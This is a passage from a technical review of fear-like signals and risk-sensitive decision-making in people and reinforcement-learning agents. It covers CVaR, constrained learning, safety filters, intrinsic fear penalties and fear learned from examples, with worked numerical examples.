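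Studies with other designs find carry-over effects, but not consistently. *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (Masters et al., 2025) found them only in men, and more strongly when the odds were unclear. Van Well and colleagues found that people took more risks after an unrelated fear had passed. If that result holds up, a temporary fear could make someone less careful overall, depending on when they make the decision.

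### Anxiety and avoidance

Clinical anxiety has a larger average effect, and researchers have tried to work out which part of a decision it changes. In *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017) separated loss aversion from *risk aversion*, a preference for certain outcomes over uncertain ones even when nobody can lose money. They expected anxious people to show more of both. The anxious group was more risk averse than the healthy group but had similar loss aversion, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference in loss aversion.

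Charpentier and colleagues suggest that anxious people may overestimate the chance of a bad outcome. Suppose the choice is between a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $5 on average, but someone who feels the chance of winning is only 35% would value it at $3.50 and take the $4, even if they disliked losses no more than other people do.

Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès (2025), in *Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines*, found the opposite in an online task. Their 54 participants with many symptoms of generalised anxiety were more loss averse than the 61 with few. None came from a clinical group, which may explain some of the disagreement. The two accounts imply different repairs for a machine, which needs a better-calibrated predictor if it overestimates the probability of harm and a smaller penalty if it exaggerates how bad the harm would be.

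It is also unclear how much ordinary anxiety changes the risks people take in daily life. *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking* (Hurd, Price and De Jesus, 2024) combined 40 correlations between trait anxiety and answers to a questionnaire about risk-taking. The average correlation was −0.04. It was stronger but still weak for recreational risks (−0.12) and social risks (−0.15).

Anxiety can also *over-generalise*, so that a person who has learned to fear one thing also fears harmless things that resemble it. Someone bitten by a German shepherd might start crossing the road to avoid poodles. If a bite is 100 times as bad as having to cross the road, and one poodle in a thousand bites, crossing does ten times as much harm as it prevents. Zhou cites a review by Hartley and Phelps (2012) in which anxious people paid more attention to threats and interpreted ambiguous situations as more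 dangerous. As a result, they avoided more situations (a lower criterion) but were no better or worse at telling them apart (unchanged discrimination).

Avoidance can also prevent a mistaken fear from being corrected. In reinforcement learning terms, the person never meets the poodle, so there is no temporal-difference error to correct its low value, even with a higher learning rate. SM has the opposite problem, since she has plenty of experience with danger but learns too little from it.

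### Better evidence or more hesitation?

Risk-taking scores alone can't show whether fear helps people process evidence or makes them slower to commit. Some researchers separate the two with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, such as "dangerous" or "safe". The drift rate, v, is how quickly useful evidence builds up. The distance between the boundaries, a, is how much evidence a person needs before giving either answer. If the process starts halfway between them and the noise has unit variance,

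probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

With the drift rate (v) and the distance between the boundaries (a) both at 1, the person is right 73% of the time and takes 0.23 time units to decide. Doubling the drift rate raises accuracy to 88% and cuts the time to 0.19 units. Doubling the distance between the boundaries also raises accuracy to 88%, but lengthens the time to 0.76 units.

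Zhou cites two studies that fitted such models, by Tipples (2018) and by Ngai and Jin (2025), to support the claim that fear makes people require more evidence before they decide. So fear changed response caution, the second of these settings. Zhou compares this with a shift in the criterion, but the two are only loosely similar. A lower c makes people readier to say "dangerous", while wider boundaries make them slower to say either "dangerous" or "safe". In the example above, c stays at 0 and measured d' rises from about 1.2 to 2.4, even though the evidence arrives no faster. Waiting for more evidence helps a building inspector who can take another look, but it could be fatal to a pedestrian with a car approaching.

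### What to expect of a machine

These findings suggest that a fear-like signal helps an agent most when it tracks an imminent hazard and the agent can respond usefully. A robot that computes f from the distance to a drop could use f to avoid falling. If f stays high because of a low battery or an earlier collision, it is more likely to shift the robot's criterion or slow its decisions, without improving discrimination. Raising f further should not be expected to increase caution proportionally. An agent that avoids everything associated with a high f may also never learn which of those things are harmless.

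Incidental fear has a weak effect on people, but its effect on machines may be stronger. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered the language model Qwen3 a choice between guaranteed sums and gambles, and introduced fear unrelated to the gambles in two ways. When a prompt told the model to simulate fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When the researchers instead added a fear direction to its internal activations, it gambled less but still responded to the payoffs.

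## Can an agent be risk-averse without anything like fear?

An agent can be risk-averse without a variable that rises with danger, because its designer can change what it maximises instead. This approach is called *risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, and a fear-like signal is unnecessary if it does no better.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach an office by a short route past an open stairwell (A) or by a longer route (B). Route A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Route B always gives 3. A's average reward is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so an ordinary reinforcement learner takes the stairwell route and falls on one trip in twenty.

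### Three ways to give losses more weight

The classical method is *exponential utility*. The designer replaces each payoff x with −e^(−βx) and has the agent maximise the average, with a larger β giving more weight to losses. Converted back into units of reward, a gamble's score is

score = −(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−βx))

Route A scores 4.2 with β = 0.001, and the robot still takes it. Route A scores 0.45 with β = 0.01 and −70 with β = 0.1, so the robot takes B in both cases. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) objected in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that exponential utility offered no obvious way to build a model-free algorithm, one that learns from experience without first estimating the environment's probabilities.

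Their own rule leaves the payoffs alone and reweights the temporal-difference errors. It multiplies bad surprises by 1 + κ and good ones by 1 − κ, where κ lies between 0 and 1 for a risk-averse agent. With κ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the robot learns from falls at a rate of 0.15 and from safe trips at a rate of 0.05. The value V of route A settles where the two pulls balance:

0.5 × 0.95 × (10 − V) = 1.5 × 0.05 × (V + 100)

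This gives V = −5, so the robot takes B, as it would for any κ above about 0.13. But a technician who reads V = −5 can't tell whether route A loses money on average or the designer chose a high κ.

The third method, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, give the formula for a finite list of outcomes. Sort them from worst to best, add up probability × payoff until the probabilities reach α, count only the part of the last outcome that fits, and divide by α. For route A and α = 0.1, the fall fills half of the worst tenth and safe trips fill the other half:

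CVaR = (0.05 × −100 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −45

Route B scores 3 at any α, so the robot takes it.

CVaR also depends on the size of a rare loss, which most healthy players of the Iowa Gambling Task did not respond to. Over the worst tenth of each deck's cards, CVaR is −$1,150 for deck B and −$200 for deck D.

This kind of risk aversion doesn't help the robot tell a stairwell from a doormat. A robot that maximises the mean takes the short route whenever its sensor puts the chance of a fall below 6.4%, while one that uses CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes takes it only below 0.64%. CVaR lowers the criterion by a factor of ten but leaves discrimination unchanged. A fear-like signal that only lowers the criterion would therefore duplicate what a designer can already get by choosing α.

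### Why the agent needs a record of its past

A robot makes many decisions in a day, and its designer may care about the day's total. Suppose each day begins with a one-in-ten chance of a lift fault that subtracts 50 from the robot's total. Whether or not the fault occurs, the robot then makes one trip by A or B. Its objective is the average total over the worst tenth of days. There are four possible plans.

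| Route after a fault | Route after no fault | Average over the worst tenth of days |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | −72.5 |
| B | A | −70.85 |
| B | B | −47 |
| A | B | −45.5 |

The best plan is to gamble on the stairwell (A) only after a fault. If the robot takes the safe option (B) on all other days, the days with a fault make up the worst tenth. Only their average then matters, and A has the better average. On a day without a fault, a fall would add a new disaster to the worst tenth, so the robot should take B.

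If the fault now happens and the robot recomputes CVaR from this moment with α still at 0.1, A scores −45 and B scores 3, leaving aside the 50 already lost. The robot takes B and abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for everything it has learned since. This *time inconsistency* lowers its score on the original measure from −45.5 to −47.

Bäuerle and Ott found a remedy in 2011, starting from another way to write CVaR:

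CVaR = the largest value, over all targets ν, of ν − (1/α) × average of max(ν − total, 0)

Once the target ν is fixed, the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall below the target, which requires tracking how much it has gained or lost so far. In the lift example, a target of −40 works.

After a fault, the robot's record is −50. Route A then ends at −40 on 95% of trips, with no shortfall, and at −150 on the other 5%, with a shortfall of 110, so its average shortfall is 5.5. Route B ends at −47, a shortfall of 7, so the robot takes A. Without a fault, the record is 0. Route A then has an average shortfall of 3 and route B has none, so the robot takes B. Keeping the record lets the robot carry out the best plan.

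*Beyond CVaR* (2025) reports the general result that the optimal policy depends on history through a single number. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls that number the agent's *stock* and rescales it when later rewards count for less. CVaR of the total reward is a property of the whole distribution of outcomes as seen from the start. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that a later decision can stay consistent with this measure only if the agent knows how that decision affects the original distribution.

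An agent with exponential utility doesn't need the record of past gains and losses. Because e^(−β(past + future)) equals e^(−β × past) × e^(−β × future), past gains and losses multiply every option's score by the same factor, so they cannot change the choice. Engineers add a record mainly for measures without this property, and *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) surveys a decade of such methods for CVaR and other kinds of utility.

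### Is the record already a mood?

The comparison has some merit, because the record builds up over the day, isn't about any particular object, and changes how the robot responds to every later risk. It can also make the robot look erratic to anyone who can't read the record, just as a fear variable can when it stays high after a near-fall.

But it changes the robot's caution in the wrong direction. The robot becomes bolder after the lift fault and more cautious after good luck. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, call this an inverted "house money" effect, after gamblers' tendency to take more risks with money they have just won. By contrast, the healthy investors in Shiv and colleagues' coin-toss experiment invested less after a loss.

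The record also measures harm that has already happened, so it isn't a fear-like signal as defined here. Unlike fear left over from a horror film, past losses are relevant to the robot's choice, because they are part of the total it is trying to protect. Still, most people wouldn't call a robot careful if it took more chances with a staircase because the lift had broken down. This objective doesn't suit a designer who wants every trip to be safe, whatever happened earlier in the day.

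### Nested CVaR

The alternative is to apply CVaR again at every step, working back from the last decision:

score = CVaR[r₀ + γ × CVaR[r₁ + γ × CVaR[r₂ + …]]]

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are successive rewards. This *nested* form is consistent over time and needs no record. In the lift example it always chooses B. Its weakness is that pessimism at one step feeds into the next.

Gagne and Dayan use a chain of four stages, each giving a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The total reward averages 3.2 over all runs and still about 0.9 over the worst tenth of complete runs, because several losses in one run are rare. Nested CVaR with the same α of 0.1 values every stage at −1 and the chain at −4, a total that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

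They also consider an agent that must survive several steps to reach a reward, with a 5% chance of dying at each. With nested CVaR at α = 0.1, the agent acts as if the chance of dying at each step were 50%. A reward of 1 three steps away has an expected value of 0.86, but the agent values it at 0.125. At α = 0.05, the agent values the reward at 0 and has no reason to pursue it.

However, nested CVaR isn't always the more cautious form. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, studied a game in which each pump of a balloon earns money but may burst it and wipe out the round's earnings. Suppose a pump pays 1 and has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon, and the player averages over the worst half of outcomes. The best number of pumps is three under CVaR set at the start of the round, and four or five under nested CVaR.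 The first number is lower because a player can only have good luck before the round ends, and each pump the balloon survives makes an agent using CVaR set at the start more cautious. A designer therefore has to work out how each form behaves in the task at hand to know which is safer.

### Avoidance and worry without a fear variable

Gagne and Dayan's interest in these measures comes from psychiatry. In one simulation, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to a goal on the right. A lava pit runs along the bottom row, and the agent's moves sometimes take it in an unintended direction. The nested agent heads straight to the top, crosses, and comes down again. The *precommitted* agent, which fixes its risk level at the start, passes closer to the pit early on and keeps further away once it has survived that stretch. Neither agent has a variable for fear, yet the nested agent behaves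 much like someone who avoids an entire neighbourhood because of one dangerous street.

Gagne and Dayan (2020) gave the wider thesis in the title of an earlier presentation, *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning*. An anxious person may be planning correctly, given an exaggerated aversion to risk. Avoidance is then the best policy, and worry is the planning done between decisions. A planner whose objective is made up entirely of worst cases has good reason to keep going over them, and Dayan connects this to rumination in *Peril, Prudence and Planning as Risk, Avoidance and Worry*.

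This shows that an extreme attitude to risk is enough to produce avoidance, but it doesn't show that anxious people have such an attitude. Gagne and Dayan concede that people may not use exactly CVaR and that existing tasks don't distinguish well between its forms.

It can be hard to tell from an animal's behaviour why it is cautious. In *Risking your Tail*, Shen and Dayan (2025) modelled 26 mice that were free to explore a new object. Twelve were "brave", five were intermediate and nine were "timid", approaching only with their tails behind them. In the model, caution could come from a prior belief about the chance of attack or from risk aversion, represented by conditional value at risk (CVaR). Shen and Dayan could not separate the two using the mice's behaviour. Charpentier and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with anxious people.

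An engineer can at least look up α in a machine. The distinction between α and a belief matters because experience can correct the belief but doesn't change the α that the designer set. Even a belief may change slowly. In the model, timid mice start with a high, inflexible estimate of danger, so they make only short visits, and the estimate has hardly fallen after ten visits without an attack.

### Do risk-averse agents avoid disasters in practice?

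To use CVaR, an agent needs more than an average value for each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of possible future returns and how likely each one is.

Trinh and colleagues built this into tree search, in which a program simulates many possible futures before it acts. They tested two versions on five simulated tasks, each with a safe option and a risky one that has a higher average return. In one task, wind can blow the agent off a cliff on the shorter path. In another, a guard may catch an agent that takes the short way through a maze. Their planners had better worst-case results and fewer catastrophes than planners that store only averages, which repeatedly favored the risky option. The averaging planners remained competitive on expected return, so the new planners were no better at exploring, as Trinh and colleagues point out, and gained only by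 keeping information about bad outcomes that averaging discards.

These tasks suit the method because the researchers designed them so that the safest action differs from the one that is best on average. Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), an agent can gather information before committing to an action. Nested CVaR at a strict setting improved the average of the worst outcomes by 0.024 to 0.040 but lowered the overall mean by 0.027 to 0.037. With mild risk aversion, the worst outcomes could become worse. An informative test makes the agent's prospects more variable, because the result may be good or bad, and the objective penalises that variability. The agent therefore tests less and takes the bold action without the protection that testing would give.

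Many distributional agents also have a theoretical problem, because they reapply the same α to their predicted future returns at every step, as the robot did when it abandoned its plan. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policy is optimal for neither the CVaR of the total return nor nested CVaR. So an agent documented as "CVaR, α = 0.1" may be optimizing an objective its designer never specified.

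*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that, under a common method of calculating CVaR, no single policy is optimal for all risk levels, and recommends training a separate policy for each level that matters. Any scheme that uses a fear variable to adjust the risk level α at run time would have to deal with this limitation.

Adjusting the risk level can still be useful. *DiffCVaR* (2026) describes a navigation system that adapts its risk level as it moves among obstacles. The paper compares the system with a safety rule that also uses CVaR and with ordinary reinforcement learning, in conditions unlike those in training.

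| Method | Collisions, more obstacles | Collisions, larger obstacles | Average travel time, more obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR rule without adaptation | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.76 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 50.4% | 5.85 |
| Adaptive CVaR | 7.8% | 3.2% | 16.25 |

In both settings, the non-adaptive CVaR rule did slightly worse than the learner with no risk measure. The adaptive system avoided most collisions and earned the highest average return, but its journeys took nearly three times as long as the ordinary learner's. Some of that gap may be an artefact, if the averages include runs that a collision cut short.

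The result makes it harder to separate risk measures from fear. If an agent accepts less risk when its surroundings look more dangerous, the variable that sets how much risk it accepts is a fear-like signal, even if its designers don't call it one.

### Constrained agents

Engineers often measure harm separately from the reward. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent maximises reward while keeping this measure, called the cost, below a limit, d. A common method subtracts λ × (cost − d) from the reward and raises the weight λ during training while the cost exceeds the limit. The weight can oscillate, which makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

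The usual test is Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) selects, an agent incurs a cost for touching or moving a hazard, leaving a safe region, or going too fast. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, and its standard limit is 25 units of cost. An agent can therefore meet the constraint while still doing a fair amount of what the constraint is meant to discourage.

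Both methods introduced in that paper substantially reduced penalties for unsafe behavior compared with an unconstrained agent, while keeping rewards competitive. One was generally more conservative. The other could earn more reward, but its results depended more on the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run. Two robots trained with the same code but different seeds could therefore differ in how safe they are, though neither has anything like an emotion.

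Average cost can also hide repeated violations. If the limit is 25 and the cost alternates between 15 and 35 between training stages, the average meets the limit even though half the stages exceed it. *CSPO* (2026) therefore reports the share of late training in which the agent exceeds its limit, how long it takes to recover, and how much reward it keeps while recovering. Its method adjusts to how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. It had few violations, recovered quickly, and kept its reward competitive.

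*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares how much reward different methods give up for safety by dividing the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in reward. A method that halves the cost and gives up 10% of the reward scores 5. The paper also repeats the calculation with pessimistic values, so that a method whose results vary widely from run to run scores lower. Researchers could use the same measure to test whether a fear-like signal provides more safety for the reward given up than an ordinary constraint does.

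Another strong baseline is a *safety filter*, a separate program that replaces dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a suitable filter can eventually reach the same performance as training under strict safety constraints. In its Safety Gymnasium experiments, approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the agents matched or outperformed constrained learners. Here too, success depends on discrimination, because the filter must recognise dangerous actions without blocking too many harmless ones.

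### Dangers missing from the data

All of these methods depend on the agent's estimate of what might happen. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested such estimates in distributional agents trained on three simplified Atari games. He looked for positions where an agent's predictions implied that its two best actions carried different risks, then restarted the game from each position 2,000 times per action and recorded the outcomes. Across 33 trained agents, the outcomes refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest predicted differences in risk and confirmed almost none.

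Agents trained with different seeds also produced different false claims. Neither combining several agents nor training them to be risk-sensitive solved the problem. Acting on their CVaR advice in the positions with the strongest claims helped in some cases and was significantly worse than chance in others.

Prasad also built a corridor in which the agent could see the size of each gamble. The same test confirmed 97% of the risk differences the agent predicted there, and ranking actions by its CVaR estimates picked the safer one at least 99% of the time. The agents could therefore represent a risk that was real and visible. The Atari games seem to have contained no risk differences as large as the agents predicted, so the errors there were false alarms.

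The opposite error is more dangerous. If the robot has a 5% chance of falling each time it takes the stairwell route, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it won't fall in its first 20 trips. Every outcome in its data is then +10, so CVaR scores the route at 10 for any α, and the robot prefers the stairwell to the detour however risk-averse its designer has made it. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule doesn't help, because there are no bad surprises for it to magnify, and neither does a constraint, because the agent has recorded no cost. A planner also misses the risk if its simulated building has no stairs.

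The robot can be cautious before its first fall only if it has a belief about danger that didn't come from its own falls. The timid mice in Shen and Dayan's model have such a belief, because they start out expecting an attack that never comes. A designer could give the robot a similar belief by adding one imaginary fall to its 20 safe trips, which makes the estimated chance of a fall 1 in 21. The average payoff of the stairwell route is then 4.8, so an ordinary learner still takes it. The route's CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes is about −42, so the risk-averse robot takes the detour.

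A fear-like signal could supply that missing belief. For instance, a programmer who knows that drops are dangerous could make the signal rise near any drop. An agent with this signal would do better than a risk-averse agent that has only its own experience, but a fair comparison would give the risk-averse agent the same information about drops.

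## Does a learned fear penalty keep an agent away from catastrophe?

A robot that has fallen many times can still forget what it learned from falling. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a learned penalty that they call *intrinsic fear* (*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, 2018, first posted in 2016).

### How an agent forgets a catastrophe

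The learner was a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action in each situation. It trains on past steps stored in a *replay buffer*. A simpler learner keeps a table with a separate entry for each situation, so its entry for the top of the stairs stays the same while the robot is elsewhere. A network uses the same weights for every situation, so training on corridors can change its estimate for the stairs.

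Suppose the buffer holds the robot's last 10,000 time steps. Once the robot has avoided the stairs for that long, the buffer contains no falls to penalize, so making the penalty larger doesn't help.

Keeping every step only slows the forgetting. If the robot has fallen 50 times in a million steps and trains on 32 random steps at a time, a fall appears in about one of every 625 updates. Between those updates, its estimate for the stairs can drift until it tries them again, falls, and relearns to avoid them. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember not to hit them.

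### The fear model

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the *fear model*, and two more experience buffers. When a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states go into a safe buffer. The *fear radius* sets how many states count as dangerous. With a radius of 5 and a catastrophe at step 40, five states go into the danger buffer and 35 into the safe one. Catastrophes are rare enough that the agent can keep all of its danger states.

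After each step, the fear model trains on equal numbers of danger states, labelled 1, and safe states, labelled 0. Its output, F, is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within the fear radius.

F overstates the risk because of the equal sampling. Suppose only 1% of the states the robot visits are danger states. A state that looks equally typical of both buffers gets F = 0.5, though its true chance of being a danger state is 1%. When F is 0.9, the true chance is about 8%, not 90%. An agent that treated F as a probability would therefore respond to weak evidence of danger, which may suit a robot whose falls are expensive.

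The agent then subtracts F, multiplied by a *fear factor* λ, from the target it learns towards:

target = reward + highest action value in the next state − λ × F(next state)

Suppose the robot is near the stairwell and values moving forward at 8 and turning back at 7.5. It moves forward, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 9. Without fear, the target is 8, so the value of moving forward stays the same. With F = 0.7 and λ = 10, the target is 1 and the temporal-difference error is −7. A learning rate of 0.1 then cuts the value of moving forward to 7.3, so the robot now prefers to turn back, even though it didn't fall on this step and its replay buffer may contain no falls.

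The method needs someone to recognise a catastrophe after it happens, but not to identify the dangers in advance. It also needs some catastrophes to learn from, so it can't protect the robot from its first fall.

### Results in five games

Lipton and colleagues designed the game Adventure Seeker to show forgetting. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and gives a reward equal to the new height. Going past either end is fatal. The player only needs to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. The DQN soon learned a good policy, but with further training it came to always move right. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

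In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. With a short fear radius, the agent survived for millions of steps in some training runs but had many catastrophes in others. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a more gradual warning. With a radius of 20, agents with intrinsic fear did far better than the ordinary DQN. A fear model can therefore be very good at telling dangerous states from safe ones and still be useless, if it is trained to count states as dangerous only when the catastrophe is too close to avoid.

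The other tests used three Atari games, with every lost life labelled as a catastrophe, a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the fearful agent earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes than the DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road, the DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes, while the fearful agent improved quickly.

In Seaquest, where a player shoots fish underwater and must surface for oxygen, reward rose but catastrophes did not fall. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent found a way to gain points by sacrificing lives. This is plausible because, under the settings used, entering five danger states and then dying reduces the agent's reward by at most about 3 units, so a risky move that gains more than that is still worthwhile. The penalty and the points are combined into a single value, so enough points can always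 outweigh the penalty. One way to keep them separate is to use a separate punishment learner.

The ordinary DQN did not receive the catastrophe labels. This matters most in Freeway, where the DQN had no reward to learn from and almost any information about cars might have helped. In the toy games, Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often, which did no better than the ordinary DQN, and they concluded that the agent needs a danger zone. The replay baseline had labels for the catastrophes but did not mark the steps leading up to them as dangerous. A closer comparison would keep those steps in memory and subtract a fixed penalty from each, without a fear model.

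### What the theorems guarantee

Lipton and colleagues also prove two theorems. The first assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the fear model is accurate. If the best policy without fear spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then the best policy with fear loses at most λε in average reward per step. When ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 for λ = 0.5 and at most 0.4 for λ = 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker. With λ = 40, the bound is no longer informative once ε reaches 0.025, because it then equals 1, the largest possible reward.

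This theorem limits lost reward but not the number of catastrophes. If λ is 0, the agent loses no reward and falls as often as before. The same inequalities do imply that the best policy with fear spends no more time in danger states than the best policy without it. But an agent can fall often while spending little time near the edge, and an agent that is still learning and forgetting follows neither policy, though its falls damage the robot too.

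The second theorem allows for errors in the fear model and shows that the reward they cost shrinks as the number of labelled states, N, grows. The proof limits the model's error rate to

3,200 × (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the VC dimension measures how flexible the model is. At 95% confidence, a model with a VC dimension of 100 needs about 330,000 labelled states before this limit falls below 100%. The proof also treats the labelled states as a sample of those the final agent will visit. An appendix adds a term for the changes in the agent's behaviour as it learns, so the guarantee is weaker when behaviour changes quickly. Shifts in behaviour are also what make a DQN forget.

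### When a penalty changes the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential* Φ, and pays the agent for the change:

extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Suppose route A past the stairwell is worth 4.5 on average and the longer route B is worth 3, as in the earlier example. A plain fear penalty of 2 for entering the landing lowers A to 2.5, so the robot switches to B. Now suppose the designer instead gives the landing a potential of −2 and everywhere else 0, with γ = 1. The robot loses 2 when it enters the landing and gets 2 back when it leaves, so A is still worth 4.5. It gets the 2 back even if it leaves by falling, because the guarantee requires the final state to have a potential of 0. The robot therefore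 still takes A and falls on one trip in twenty.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that this is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. With any other kind, the designer must know more about the environment to be sure the best policy stays the same. Intrinsic fear is one of these other kinds, because the agent never gets the penalty back. Lipton and colleagues rely on such knowledge, namely that the best policy rarely enters danger states.

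Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner with a potential-based reward makes the same updates as one that starts with suitably adjusted action values. A fear penalty of this form therefore works like an initial belief that experience can correct. It may help an agent avoid danger early in training, but it doesn't make the agent permanently more careful.

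Whether a designer should want the plain penalty depends on whether the original reward was right. If −100 is the right reward for a fall, A is the better route, and the penalty of 2 makes the robot lose 1.5 in reward per trip on average. If the reward for a fall should have been −200, A is worth −0.5 and the penalty corrects the designer's mistake, but the designer could have corrected it by changing −100 to −200. The best argument for a separate fear model is therefore that it can retain what it learned about a danger that the main network would forget, whatever reward the designer sets for a fall.

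Penalties outside the potential-based form can also have side effects. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in reward design to such rewards, and one of the fear-based agents discussed below learned to end its life early.

### Fear from examples

An agent could also learn fear from someone else's examples, as children do from a parent's warnings. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) tests this in Sidewalk, a simulated street where the agent must walk along the pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty, so the agent gets no direct signal that this was a mistake.

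The researchers made 38 short sequences in which the agent approached the road and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. A memory network learned to compare the agent's last three views with these examples. When these views resembled the dangerous examples closely enough to pass a threshold, the agent received a penalty. The threshold determined whether a vague resemblance was enough or a close match was needed.

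In another condition, the researchers used their earlier method, which compares single images and always gives some penalty. All agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The results are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps each.

| Condition | Episode length | Fear penalty per episode | Penalty per step | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
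| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | −6.2 | −0.05 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | −3.6 | −0.03 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | −9.5 | −0.09 | 0.001 |
| Single images | 61 | −29.6 | −0.49 | 0.000 |

With the low and middle thresholds, agents survived 12% to 18% longer than without fear, but none of them learned the task. If reaching the goal earned 0.5, an average reward of 0.001 would mean one success in 500 episodes. For comparison, Sanchez and colleagues cite an offline method that starts from a known optimal policy and averages 0.769. Because the agents so rarely reached the goal, a long episode mostly means the agent stayed out of the road, and an agent that stood still for 150 steps would have the best possible survival time.

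Agents with the high threshold had shorter episodes than agents with no fear, and a larger total penalty than agents with the other two thresholds. They apparently approached the road more often, because the penalty started only when their view closely matched an example. They also had the highest peak task reward of the online agents, 0.082, so Sanchez and colleagues describe a trade-off between exploring and staying safe.

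The single-image agents died soonest. At about −0.49 per step, an agent would accumulate a penalty of about 73 by surviving all 150 steps, but only about 30 by dying at step 61. Reaching the goal could not make up for that difference, so walking into the road was a sensible response to the penalty. A potential-based penalty would have avoided this problem, and it might have been enough here, because the best route to the goal already stays out of the road.

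Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to the over-generalised fear of anxious people. They expected it to produce the longest episodes, but the middle threshold did, perhaps because the low-threshold agents found the goal more often. Changing the threshold moves only the criterion, and they did not measure the memory network's discrimination in Sidewalk.

The agent without fear received none of the 76 labelled sequences. The single-image agents received the last frame of each sequence, yet they did much worse than the agent without fear. So the labels alone don't explain the longer survival, and the form of the penalty matters. A more useful baseline would have used all three frames in an ordinary safety filter.

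Fear that an agent learns from examples may also transfer unpredictably. Sanchez, Sahin and Heard, in *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained the single-image memory network in an empty room and then used it in four other simulated worlds. In a world with moving obstacles, networks with 68% to 95% training accuracy produced avoidance, but one with 100% did not, apparently because it had learned details specific to the empty room. In a world with a gap in a wall of lava, a network with 100% accuracy worked. In a third world, only a network with 72% accuracy worked, and one with 80% failed. Training accuracy therefore didn't predict whether the agent would avoid the danger.

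### A fear field around known dangers

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) gave its baseline the same danger labels. Both versions of the agent used a *shield*, a kind of safety filter. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a shield can provide formal safety guarantees but relies on the agent having a good model of the world.

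The agent had to cross a frozen lake of 100 squares, 16 of them holes. It had the locations of all the holes. After 350 episodes the ice became slippery, so each action moved the agent two squares instead of one. An agent two squares from a hole would then predict that one step forward was safe, take it, and fall in.

The fear field adds a safety margin around every hole, as wide as the model's latest prediction error. After one slip, the error is one square, so the shield also blocks moves that the model predicts will end next to a hole. The margin disappears once the model has relearned how the robot moves. In the terms of the first section, the margin is closer to anxiety than to fear, because it responds to uncertainty about where the robot will end up.

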